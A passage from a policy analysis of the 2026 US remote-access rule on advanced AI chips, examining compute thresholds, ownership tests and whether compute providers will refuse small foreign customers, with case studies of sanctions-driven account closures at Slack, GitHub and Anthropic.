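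BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial it long applied to sales of advanced chips to China, but applicants cannot easily predict the outcome. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media companies show their users, rests on BIS's view that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The same chips can also train a language model, so a data centre that relies on the exemption needs some way to know that its tenant has not switched to other work. Many providers, however, have promised not to look at what their tenants run.

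#### The five added countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the tenants will be. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

Trade figures partly support the worry about Malaysia and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, which suggests that most of these servers travel through other countries. Servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price typical of AI machines. The figures don't trace individual shipments, so they cannot show which chips were shipped in breach of the rules.

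Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence for these five countries, provided the exporter reports the transaction. A large American cloud can therefore keep adding chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian neocloud must wait for a licence. A startup in Kuala Lumpur is not itself a restricted customer, but a local provider may have fewer chips to rent to it.

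### The threshold in chips

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP applies to computing capacity. The equivalent number of chips is the threshold divided by the TPP of a single chip, measured in the number format that gives the highest TPP.

Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the newer B200 about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations. That gives:

H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

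B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

The 759th H200 or the 334th B200 would cross the threshold. (TPP does not count the higher speeds that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" data, in which many values are zero, so these calculations leave out those speeds.) The H200's TPP is below the ceiling of 21,000 for sales to China, and the B200's is well above it.

As chips get faster, it will take fewer of them to reach the threshold. For example, 100 chips with a TPP of 120,000 each would be enough. If BIS doesn't change the threshold, a company that rents the same number of the newest chips every year will gradually approach it.

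For a small company, though, 758 H200s is a lot of hardware. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting them for a year would cost about $20 million. A four-person startup that wants 30 of them would use 474,720 TPP, about 4 per cent of the threshold.

The threshold catches much smaller projects than Egan and Heim had in mind. Together, 758 H200s can perform at most about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second in the 16-bit format. Even at that rate, they would need about ten months to match the computation used to train GPT-4. A customer just over the new threshold could therefore run its chips for most of a year without reaching the level at which Egan and Heim wanted checks to begin. The rule also covers running models, not only training them.

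Because TPP measures capacity, the length of a rental does not affect whether it exceeds the threshold. A Chinese-owned startup that rented 1,000 H200s for one weekend would exceed it, while one that rented 700 for two years would not, if it were the only such tenant. This is awkward for customers who need a lot of compute for a short time. The threshold as law firms describe it has no minimum period, though BIS could reasonably decide that a weekend is not "significant" compute.

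An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several linked data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Digital links count, so the distance between sites makes no difference. For example, an operator might provide 300 H200s to Chinese companies at each of three linked sites. Each site would supply about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they would supply 14.2 million, and the operator would need a licence.

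### Startups and researchers outside the licence requirement

Most small customers fall outside the licence requirement, many of them for more than one reason. A startup with headquarters in London and investors in several countries is outside it unless its ultimate parent has headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. An Iranian doctoral student at a European university is outside it too, although Iran is a D:5 country, because the university is the customer and has its headquarters in Europe. If the student rented thirty chips privately, a test based on headquarters would fit badly, and the amount would in any case be tiny. (Sanctions on Iran are a separate matter.)

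Even a startup in Shanghai may rent a few dozen chips from an overseas data centre without a licence, as long as the data centre stays below the threshold. A Chinese university laboratory that wants fifty H200s seems to be able to do the same. The text itself poses the greatest risk to small Chinese tenants of a data centre that already has large Chinese tenants, since regulators may add their chips together.

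It can be hard to tell where a company has its headquarters. For example, the founders of a Chinese startup may move to Singapore and register a new parent company there, but leave half of the engineers in Hangzhou. A provider would have to judge whether the headquarters is now in Singapore, and may be reluctant to do so for a customer that wants only thirty chips.

Operators could in principle leave most small tenants unchecked and still be sure of staying below the threshold. A stand-alone data centre with 700 H200s and no other advanced chips cannot reach the threshold, whoever its tenants are. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 H200s could verify who owns the large tenants that use 9,500 of them, confirm that none has a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and rent out the other 500 without asking about ownership. Even if all the small tenants were Chinese, they would have only about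 7.9 million TPP between them.

But BIS wrote that data centres must perform robust due diligence "on their customers", and its summary did not limit this to large customers. It may have meant only as much checking as an operator needs to stay under the threshold, in which case the 500-chip calculation would be enough. An operator that reads the sentence literally will ask the four-person startup for a list of its shareholders.

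## How far the banking mechanism carries over to compute

Writers often compare customer checks by cloud providers with those by banks, as Nover did, but few seem to have asked in print whether cloud providers would also refuse customers as banks have. Egan and Heim drew lessons from finance about cost, enforcement and evasion, but not about de-risking. They acknowledged that critics call bank checks costly and burdensome, but expected a high threshold and well-resourced providers to prevent the same problem in compute.

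The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, opposed the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud providers. It warned that without clear guidance, providers that could afford it would "overreach by default". It mainly meant that they would collect information from every customer, though the same pressure could lead them to refuse some. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also opposed the proposal, warning of harm to civil society organisations and marginalised people. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) opposes it too, and in a separate text on banks the advocacy group blames compliance costs and ambiguous rules for hasty account closures.

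A bank keeps a customer if *r* − *c* − *pL* is above zero, where *r* is the margin before checks, *c* the cost of checks, *p* the chance of a punished violation and *L* the resulting loss. Premise 3, that screening duties give compute providers similar incentives, therefore has to be tested for each of these terms.

### Margins when chips are idle or scarce

Unlike a bank, which can open an account without closing another, a data centre cannot rent the same chip to two customers at once. A customer's value to a compute provider therefore depends on who else wants the chips.

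A provider with idle chips has already paid for them, so most of the rental price is margin. Suppose an H200 rents for $3 an hour, of which 30 cents goes on electricity and support. A startup that rents eight of them for six months earns the provider about $94,600 before the cost of checks, about 47 times what the corner shop earned its bank in a year. Few checks would cost enough to make such a customer unprofitable.

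If the data centre is full, however, another tenant may take the eight chips a day later at the same price. The provider then gains only one day's margin, about $520, by accepting the startup. Chips were scarce for at least part of the market in November 2026, when The Information reported that resellers were struggling to get enough capacity.

Some of the resulting exclusion is commercial and has nothing to do with screening. A provider may prefer one tenant with a three-year contract to fifty startups even if checking the startups is free. But when two applicants are otherwise equal, a provider with a waiting list has a reason to choose the one who needs less checking, a choice banks rarely face.

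Providers also have a reason to keep small customers that mostly doesn't apply to banks. An AI startup may need a thousand times as many chips in three years, while a corner shop will probably remain small. Large cloud providers give startups free credits in the hope of keeping them as they grow. The prospect of growth adds to *r*, though less for a reseller that may not have the chips to serve the startup later.

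### What a check costs

In its analysis of the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an employee would need 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the information and record the result. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition puts the Commerce Department's cost estimate at $39 per check and calls it far too low. It cites a 2022 survey of global banks in which one know-your-customer review took between 31 and 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500.

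The two sets of figures probably describe different customers. The months-long reviews in the survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, are likely to concern companies with complicated ownership. The banks that GAO studied spent an average of $15 checking a new account, less than the department expected cloud providers to spend.

The average cost of checking a customer is a poor guide to whether a provider will refuse one. If 95 customers in 100 take five minutes to check and the other five take five hours each, the average is about 20 minutes, as the department estimated. At the same hourly rate, each difficult customer would cost $585 to check. A provider deciding whether to accept a startup with foreign shareholders will consider that cost rather than the $39 average.

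Foreign customers are especially likely to be hard to verify. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that where electronic identification is not widely available, staff have to check documents by hand, remotely and in many languages. Most cloud providers are not equipped to do this. Commenters told the department that providers normally asked for little more than an email address and a means of payment. Banks already had compliance departments when their duties grew stricter, but many cloud providers would have to build one. Egan and Heim, however, expect that providers will be able to hire from finance, and that customers will have the documents ready because their banks already ask for them.

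Part of the cost does not depend on the number of customers. Under the proposal, each provider would have spent an estimated 8 to 24 hours a year reviewing and certifying its programme. A hyperscaler can spread such costs over millions of accounts, but a reseller might have only forty. The department did not know how many resellers there were, so it put the number of affected firms at between 25 and 1,837 and the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, or roughly $11,000 to $93,000 per firm. The higher count includes every American telecommunications reseller, about 99 per cent of which had fewer than 500 employees.

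The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called the checks costly, "especially to small businesses", but large companies objected too. Microsoft asked the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", although it had called for customer checks on advanced AI (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). All these companies and trade groups had an interest in a lighter rule, so their estimates are probably high.

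Checks can also drive customers away. ITIF argues that law-abiding foreign customers might switch to a non-American cloud to avoid the risk of US government interference, and earlier commenters had made a similar point to the department. The risk of losing customers gives providers a reason to ask fewer questions, but it does little to help applicants whom they cannot accept without asking.

### Hidden owners and metered chips

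The chance of a violation, *p*, depends on what the provider can find out. ITIF expects dishonest customers to use stolen payment details, shell companies and verified accounts bought from others. The provider may also deal only with a reseller and have no contact with the end user.

Ownership rules make the search harder. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to foreign firms in which they own at least 50 per cent, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Comparing an applicant's name with a list is no longer enough under such a rule. Axios expected "a major new layer of work" for AI companies in *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025). BIS soon suspended the rule after trade talks with China. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended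 it, according to the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

A provider also cannot rely on where a company operates, because the licence requirement for chips depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained such chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. That suspicion may now make honest Malaysian startups look riskier to providers.

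A compute provider knows from its bills how much it has supplied and can cut a customer off at any time, whereas a bank may learn that a customer was laundering money only after the money has gone. If the law allows up to a certain number of chips, the provider can stop supplying them before it reaches that limit. A bank can't rule out risk by limiting a customer's payments in the same way, because even a small payment can finance terrorism.

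Metering helps much less with rules about how customers use the chips. A group of trade associations including CCIA (2024) told the department that providers do not readily have access to information about customers' AI training practices, which the 2024 proposal would have required them to report. The remote access rule depends mainly on quantity and headquarters location, so *p* should be lower under it than under a rule that requires providers to judge what a customer is doing.

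Because the remote access rule also depends on what the supplier knows, a provider that checks carefully but is deceived by a convincing forgery has a good defence. If providers could count on that defence, premise 3 would be much weaker. But officials can infer knowledge from warning signs that a provider ignored, and the rule is too new to have an enforcement record, so nobody yet knows how many questions they will expect a provider to ask a tenant with thirty chips.

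### Fines and the loss of chips

American export law sets a maximum civil penalty per violation of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. The 2024 proposal used a similar formula with a base of $250,000. It also allowed criminal fines of up to $1 million for wilful violations, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. The Global Network Initiative noted that the senior managers designated as responsible might be personally liable for some failures. That would give them the same reason for caution as a bank's compliance officers.

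For a single small customer, these limits keep the fine fairly low. Renting eight H200s for six months costs $105,120, and twice that is still below $300,000. A provider could commit several violations with one customer, but the total would be far below the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid. Large export penalties have followed large sales. In 2023, for instance, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives without a licence.

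Losing access to chips could cost a provider much more than the fine. BIS can bar an offender from receiving American technology, and unlicensed data centres risk export restrictions under the remote access rule. A data centre with 10,000 H200s takes in at most about $263 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. As faster chips appear, customers will pay less for the data centre's old ones, and an operator that cannot buy replacements may eventually lose most of its business. It is in a similar position to a small bank that relies on one correspondent for dollars.

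Neither banks nor compute providers face much of a penalty for wrongly refusing an applicant. ITIF notes that providers have limited legal protection if they disrupt a legitimate customer by mistake, so a customer with a contract may be able to claim damages, while an applicant without one usually can't. As in banking, it is cheaper to refuse an applicant than to cut off a customer later.

### Three applicants

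Suppose a data centre in Norway belongs to an American company and has 10,000 H200s. It rents 700 of them to Chinese companies, and it has checked its other large tenants. The remote access threshold allows up to 758 H200s, so the data centre can rent 58 more to Chinese companies without a licence.

Each chip earns $2.70 an hour after running costs. If the data centre is full, an existing tenant that needs no new checks would take any free chips after a day, so *r* is one day's margin. The table shows what three applicants are worth. The check costs for the second and third applicants, and all the probabilities and losses, are assumptions.

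| Applicant | *r* with idle chips | *r* when full | *c* | *pL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person US startup, 8 chips for six months | $94,600 | $520 | $39 to $4,500 | About zero |
| Malaysian startup with a Chinese investor, 64 chips for a year | $1.51 million | $4,150 | $20,000 | $50,000 to $2.5 million |
| Iranian doctoral student in Germany, 30 chips for a week | $13,600 | $1,940 | $1,000 to $15,000 | $1,000 |

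For the American startup, the decision depends on the cost of checks, *r*. Even if the startup secretly belonged to a Chinese company, its eight chips would bring the restricted total to only 708. If the operator has idle chips, it should accept the startup at any plausible cost of checks. If the data centre is full, accepting the startup is worthwhile when the check costs $39, roughly breaks even at $500 and loses the operator money at $4,500.

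When the operator has idle chips, whether it should accept the Malaysian startup depends on *L*. A fund in Shanghai owns 30 per cent of the startup and the founders say they own the rest, which would not make it a Chinese company under the rule. But suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a Chinese parent secretly controls the founders' shares and, if one does, a 20 per cent chance that officials find out and conclude that the operator avoided the truth. Then *p* is 1 per cent. If the operator expects to lose $5 million in fines and legal costs, *pL* is $50,000 and it should accept. If it fears losing its chip supply, at a cost of $250 million, *pL* is $2.5 million and it should refuse. The operator breaks even at an *L* of about $149 million. When the data centre is full, the $20,000 cost of the check alone is enough reason to refuse.

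But the operator could also offer the startup 58 chips instead of 64. The total would then stay within the threshold no matter who owned the startup, so *p* would fall to almost zero, and the operator would give up less than a tenth of the margin. A bank has no equally simple way to remove the risk of serving a customer it is unsure about.

The student's case depends mostly on *c*, the cost of checking. Thirty chips would not take the operator over the threshold, but US sanctions generally forbid it to supply services to Iran or to people who ordinarily live there. The student lives in Germany but might use the chips during a visit home to Iran. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that this leads to a penalty, and the operator would then lose $1 million, the expected loss *pL* is only $1,000. An operator with a routine for such applicants could check the student's residence for another $1,000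 and make a profit if it has idle chips. One that needs a $15,000 opinion from an outside lawyer would lose about $2,400, which is the same problem as in the corner shop's case.

If the university signs the contract, the operator checks the university once, and the student's nationality may not come up. Even the strict January 2026 terms for chip sales to China did not single out nationality. Under those terms, as published in the Federal Register, exporters must list remote users who are located in Iran or whose ultimate parent company is there, which would not include a student living in Germany.

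On these figures, premise 3 is strongest when a data centre is full or its operator fears for its chip supply. It is weak when chips are idle and the operator expects at most a fine. Different assumptions would change the break-even points, but a provider is unlikely to refuse an ordinary domestic startup just to save the cost of checking it, unless another customer is waiting for the chips.

### Differences that could protect small customers

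High thresholds are the clearest difference from banking. Egan and Heim's threshold and the 10^26 operations they later supported as a first threshold would both exempt almost every startup and university laboratory. A bank has to identify even a customer who wants to deposit $50.

A threshold protects small customers only if providers don't need to check them. Under the remote access rule, an operator near the limit has a reason to ask even small tenants who they are. Heim and Egan also wanted providers to share information on customers approaching the threshold they proposed, and to report every six months how much compute each region was using. They suggested that a sharp rise in small-scale use from China could be a reason to tighten the controls. A cautious provider might therefore start questioning customers well below the official threshold. But a data centre with no large Chinese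 tenants has a wide margin below the limit, and thresholds remain the best reason to expect less de-risking than in banking.

AI compute also has relatively few large customers, who use most of the chips. Their bills easily cover the cost of checking them thoroughly. But a provider with such customers can more easily do without small ones. If large customers use 9,500 of a provider's 10,000 chips, it could drop all its small customers and lose at most about 5 per cent of its revenue, or much less if the large customers want the remaining chips. Neoclouds that specialise in startups would lose far more by doing this.

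Competition gives providers a reason to accept good customers, who would otherwise go to rivals, but it does little when every firm faces the same costs and the same fear of punishment. Thousands of American banks compete, and remittance firms still had trouble finding accounts. Compute providers differ more from one another in the risks they face. An operator that already rents 750 chips to Chinese companies has a strong reason to refuse the Malaysian startup, while one that rents none to Chinese companies can accept it at almost no risk. A general shortage of chips would weaken this protection, because no provider would need the startup's business.

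A compute provider also has no duty to examine everything its customer does. Banks must monitor payments for as long as an account is open, and this makes up much of the cost of serving a remittance firm. ITIF regards bank reporting as a poor model for cloud providers, partly because banks see the content of transactions and cloud providers generally do not. Less monitoring means a lower *c*, but it also gives an honest customer less chance to build a reassuring record. A bank with doubts about a customer can file a report and keep the customer, and a safe harbour protects it when it reports. ITIF notes that this protection does not apply to cloud providers. A compute provider with doubts about a small customer may therefore see little choice but to accept or refuse it, though it can offer fewer chips if the number of chips is its only concern.

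### Where a refused customer could go

Premise 4 is that refused customers lack equally good alternatives. A startup's obvious alternative is another cloud. If the two-person American startup had to pay $4 per chip-hour there instead of $3, eight chips for six months would cost it an extra $35,040. That would hurt a company with two employees, but the company could still get compute. A delay of several months could do more damage if the founders have money for only a year.

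If an operator in Norway refused the Malaysian startup, it could legally rent 64 of the same chips in Texas. The remote access rule does not apply in the United States, and neither, it seems, does any general duty to identify customers. Renting there would not suit a startup whose customers require their data to stay in Malaysia, and an American provider might still refuse it out of caution. The option would also become less attractive if the United States adopted something like the 2024 proposal.

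Commenters on that proposal expected foreign customers to move the other way, from American clouds to foreign ones. Moving would have let them escape the proposed rule, which applied to American companies. It would help less with the remote access rule, which applies to the chips, whoever owns them. A French or Emirati provider with Nvidia chips has the same reason to be careful as an American one with a data centre in Norway.

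Older chips are another possibility. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, performs about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is below the level at which US rules treat a chip as advanced. By raw speed, thirty V100s would need about eight weeks to do what thirty H200s can do in one. A student might accept that for a small experiment. But a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 for an H200, so large models are much harder to run on it. A startup that has to answer its users within a second may find old chips useless.

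Chinese AI chips are closer to Nvidia's in speed, but they carry their own legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, even outside China. Developers would also have to adapt code written for Nvidia's software. Egan and Heim saw dependence on that software as an advantage for the United States, because it gives developers less reason to build alternatives. It also makes switching more expensive for a refused customer. A Chinese startup whose engineers already know the domestic chips would switch more easily than a Malaysian one.

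University clusters could serve the Iranian student better than a commercial cloud, since the university already knows who the student is and usually charges little or nothing. But the student has to queue and may get four chips at a time instead of thirty, so a one-week experiment could take nearly two months. Companies usually cannot use these machines for commercial work, and many universities have few modern chips.

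Customers may also need less compute than they asked for, because some can adapt an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, instead of paying to train their own. A startup building an assistant for Malaysian lawyers could adapt such a model on eight chips in a few days, though it would still need chips to serve its users, or another company to run the model for it. A researcher studying how a model's abilities develop during training gains much less from a finished model and would still have to find the chips to train one.

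## Refusals of users from sanctioned and rival countries by technology companies

The costs and risks in the Iranian student's case were assumptions, but technology companies have made decisions about real people in similar positions for more than a decade. Most of these companies sell messaging, code storage or access to AI models rather than chips, so their decisions are only indirect evidence for premise 3, that screening duties give compute providers incentives like those of banks. Still, they faced much the same problem, because the law forbade them to serve some people and they had no cheap way to identify them.

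In 2012, an Apple employee refused to sell a laptop to a customer who was speaking Persian, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. The State Department responded that no US law or policy stopped Apple from selling to Iranian citizens, or people of Iranian descent, who would use the product in the United States. A year later, Airbnb removed an Iranian user who lived in Switzerland, then reversed the decision after EFF objected.

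### Location as a substitute for legal status

Whether US sanctions on Iran cover a user depends mostly on where the user lives. An internet company often doesn't know that, but it can see the user's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and roughly indicates its location.

On 19 December 2018, Slack, a workplace messaging service, updated how it used location data to comply with sanctions. The update closed accounts linked to embargoed countries, including those of people living elsewhere. Associated Press' *Slack* (2018) reported complaints from users in Canada and Belgium. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Slack deletes accounts associated with Iran, apologises to those mistakenly blocked* mentions a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and people who had recently travelled to Iran. Some of them kept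 their paid accounts and lost only free public groups. That fits the profit formula, since a free user brings in almost no revenue, though it may simply reflect how Slack's software worked.

Two days later, Slack apologised in *An apology and an update* (2018), admitting "a series of mistakes" and stating that it held no information about users' nationality or ethnicity. There is no particular reason to doubt this, and it helps explain the errors, because a system that uses only IP addresses may not distinguish a student who logged in during a family visit to Tehran from one who lives there. In a reply to the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), Slack acknowledged that it had wrongly closed the accounts of users of Iranian descent outside Iran, but it declined to say how many people were affected.

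By the time it apologised, Slack had restored most of the accounts it had closed in error. It also announced that it would soon block connections from embargoed countries. Travellers to those countries would keep their accounts and regain access when they left. Blocking connections uses the same easily obtained data but does far less damage than closing accounts. The case is an imperfect example of de-risking because Slack seems to have made a technical mistake rather than decided to drop Iranians abroad.

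In July 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service for storing and sharing code, restricted paid accounts and private code stores, known as repositories, in Iran, Syria and Crimea, but left public repositories open. Its chief executive, Nat Friedman, wrote that it had tried to do no more than the law required, according to GeekWire. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) contrasts this approach with that of companies that block sanctioned countries entirely, and notes that sanctions designed for traditional trade leave digital companies with some legal uncertainty.

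GitHub works out a user's location from sources such as IP addresses and payment history, and its policy rules out using nationality or ethnicity. Users can appeal a restriction by sending information that shows it was a mistake. But *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, by a project team at New York University, reports that users received little or no notice in 2019. GitHub also believed the law barred it from allowing downloads from restricted private repositories. GitHub did let users make private repositories public, so some developers could recover their own code only by publishing it.

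GitHub's restrictions in Iran lasted about eighteen months. Its *Advancing developer freedom* (January 2021) announced that the US government had licensed the company to offer Iranian developers all its services, private and public, free and paid.

### Services that stay closed after the law changes

GitHub obtained a specific licence, which permits a named applicant to do something that sanctions would otherwise forbid. The U.S. Treasury also issues general licences, which any company may use without applying. In September 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, it issued General License D-2, which expanded an earlier general licence so that technology companies could offer Iranians more internet services.

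Iranian-American and human rights groups said that companies had made limited use of the previous version, D-1. In a joint statement, Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Treasury’s New General License D2 Advances Internet Freedom in Iran*, they complained that companies had refused to supply even products that were "clearly legal" under it. NIAC (2022) then urged Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the cloud company DigitalOcean to use D-2. Amazon had removed cloud access for developers and companies in Iran in August 2019, according to TNW's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021). The groups were campaigning for wider access and may have read the law more generously than a company's lawyers would.

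The profit formula suggests why a general licence may achieve less than a specific one. Under a general licence, each company has to judge whether its service qualifies and may face a penalty if it is wrong. The chance of a punished violation, *p*, is therefore low but not zero, while Iranian customers bring in little money. GitHub's specific licence reduced *p* to almost zero for the services it named, but GitHub warns that its payment processors may still block payments from Iran. A company permitted to serve a customer can thus lose the sale because another company is cautious, much as a small bank may drop a remittance shop to please its correspondent bank.

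It is also unclear how much a general licence for internet services would help an Iranian AI developer. Guidance from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2024), covers cloud providers whose customers outside Iran serve people in Iran. OFAC also encourages companies to apply for a specific licence to support internet freedom in ways that the general licence does not allow. But thirty chips for training a model are hard to describe as a communication tool, so a cloud company that refuses to rent them to a laboratory in Tehran may be obeying the law rather than over-complying.

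A similar doubt applies to Opinio Juris' *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026), a legal commentary that attributes the exclusion of Iranian students and researchers from technical software to over-compliance. One of its examples is Autodesk, whose terms prohibit access from sanctioned locations and whose services return errors to Iranian connections. Blocking access harms students, but it is over-compliance only if Autodesk could legally have served them.

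Syria is a better test because the US government relaxed its restrictions on the whole country. On 23 May 2025, the Treasury issued General License 25, which EFF says allows technology companies to serve Syrians. According to EFF, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon had restricted many services there, either because the law required it or out of caution. GitHub reopened its private and paid services to Syrians after the government eased both sanctions and export controls.

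Others took longer. Wheeler (2026) reports in *Mrhbaan Syria! Fedora now available in Syria* that Fedora, a free operating system, did not lift its block on Syrian IP addresses until February 2026, more than eight months after the general licence. LWN's *Fedora now available in Syria* quotes Wheeler's explanation that opening the firewall "took seconds" but followed months of conversations. Some of the delay may have been legally justified, since export controls are separate from sanctions. A single forum post, *Request to Restore Full GitLab Access for Users in Syria*, is weak evidence that the code-hosting service GitLab was still restricting Syrians after the legal changes. Access Now, another digital-rights group, argues that technology companies remain wary of US law even after legal bars are gone.

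People in a sanctioned country thus tended to regain access only after a regulator had explicitly allowed it, sometimes long after. Slack and Airbnb needed no new permission to readmit people who lived elsewhere, because the law had never required them to refuse those users. Complaints could correct a company's mistake about where someone lived but not resolve its doubts about what the law allowed.

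### Anthropic's bar on Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not offer its services in China, but some Chinese companies kept access through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. The Malaysian startup, with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder, would be below that threshold, but a software studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent company would exceed it.

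Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives security reasons for the change: Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Chinese-owned companies could use Claude to help develop rival AI models. It does not cite any law that required the change. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes the change as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, and quotes an executive's estimate that it would affect revenues in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

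The policy resembles de-risking in that Anthropic treated these companies as a class, without assessing whether each one posed a danger. But Anthropic probably didn't adopt it to save on checks, since the policy gives up so much revenue and requires tracing owners through chains of subsidiaries. Anthropic also campaigns for strong export controls, which makes its security explanation more believable. No screening duty caused the policy, so it provides little support for premise 3.

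The policy was also hard to enforce. In July 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to get around it, and that Anthropic had increased its efforts to detect this. Large groups can probably set up such arrangements more easily than small startups can, so the companies that lose access may not be the ones that worried Anthropic most.

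### Nationality and identity checks

On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Kahn (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

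The government intended to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not identify which users were American. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic turned everyone away, like the bank that could not tell honest applicants from fronts, but it could not have had a reliable check ready that evening however much it spent.

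The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic could reopen because the legal requirement had gone, whether or not it could verify nationality by then. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. The remote access rule is much easier to comply with than this order was, because it uses a headquarters test and allows 90 days for existing tenants.

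Anthropic began introducing identity checks for some users in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. A user may have to upload a government identity document and take a selfie. In October, Russian citizens living abroad complained that Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded their passports. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand, but Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a customer there with a four-year visa who lost his account two days after paying for his subscription. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

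Anthropic's published policy restricts locations and company ownership and does not mention citizenship. If nationality alone caused these bans, Anthropic was refusing people whom its policy allows it to serve. But Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that no independently verified evidence shows that it did, and Anthropic had not commented on the complaints.

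Account history is a plausible alternative explanation for the bans. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists "account creation from an unsupported location" among the reasons for a ban after verification, so someone who opened an account in Moscow and then moved to Auckland could lose it even though they now live in a supported country. A Russian passport might also have prompted a closer look at other signs, such as past connections from Russia. One banned user in Georgia published a letter that referred to "a large number of signals" but did not name any.

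Reports from Chinese users also suggest that their passports alone did not determine whether they kept their accounts. Some passed the check with a Chinese passport and kept access, while others lost it after Anthropic had accepted the document, in one case after a second review on 12 November. All of these reports come from users who chose to post about their experience, and Anthropic had released no totals for checks or closures. The reports show that some people abroad lost access soon after a check, but not how often this happened or whether citizenship was the reason.

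### Evidence on developers and researchers

The best data on people who lost access to a technical tool come from GitHub. In *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024) collected 156,493 profiles from eight countries and regions, some sanctioned, such as Iran, and some not, such as Greece and Kenya. They followed 5,743 developers in Iran who had registered before the restrictions. During the restrictions, 1,947 of these developers (about 34 per cent) stopped contributing, and almost 96 per cent of them later returned.

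The second figure, the high rate of return, is largely a result of how Fan and colleagues chose their sample. To limit the study to active users, they removed everyone who had made no contributions in 2022, the year after Iran regained full access. A developer who gave up on GitHub in 2019 and never came back would therefore normally be missing from the sample, so the true share of developers who stopped was probably above 34 per cent.

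Some of those developers may have stopped for reasons unrelated to sanctions, and Fan and colleagues do not report how many Greek or Kenyan developers took a similar break. Those who continued may not have evaded any restrictions, because public repositories had stayed open. Fan and colleagues also found that activity grew in all eight places in 2020, and they do not attribute all of Iran's later growth to the licence.

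There is little evidence specific to AI compute, and none of these cases includes a count of researchers who lost chips or cloud credits because of their nationality. The closest case is Amazon's withdrawal of cloud services from Iran. TNW reports that developers there then struggled to find hosting. Building their own was expensive because equipment was hard to get. This supports premise 4, that refused customers lack equally good alternatives, but these developers were inside a sanctioned country, and a researcher in Germany with an Iranian passport has more options.

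Fan and colleagues think a proper study would have to survey the affected developers, but doubt this will be possible on such a sensitive subject. An experiment like the one Findley and colleagues ran on banks might be easier. Researchers at one European university could send compute providers requests for thirty chips that differ only in the applicant's stated nationality, and compare the replies.

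## What suppliers, lenders and data centres did after the November 2026 rule

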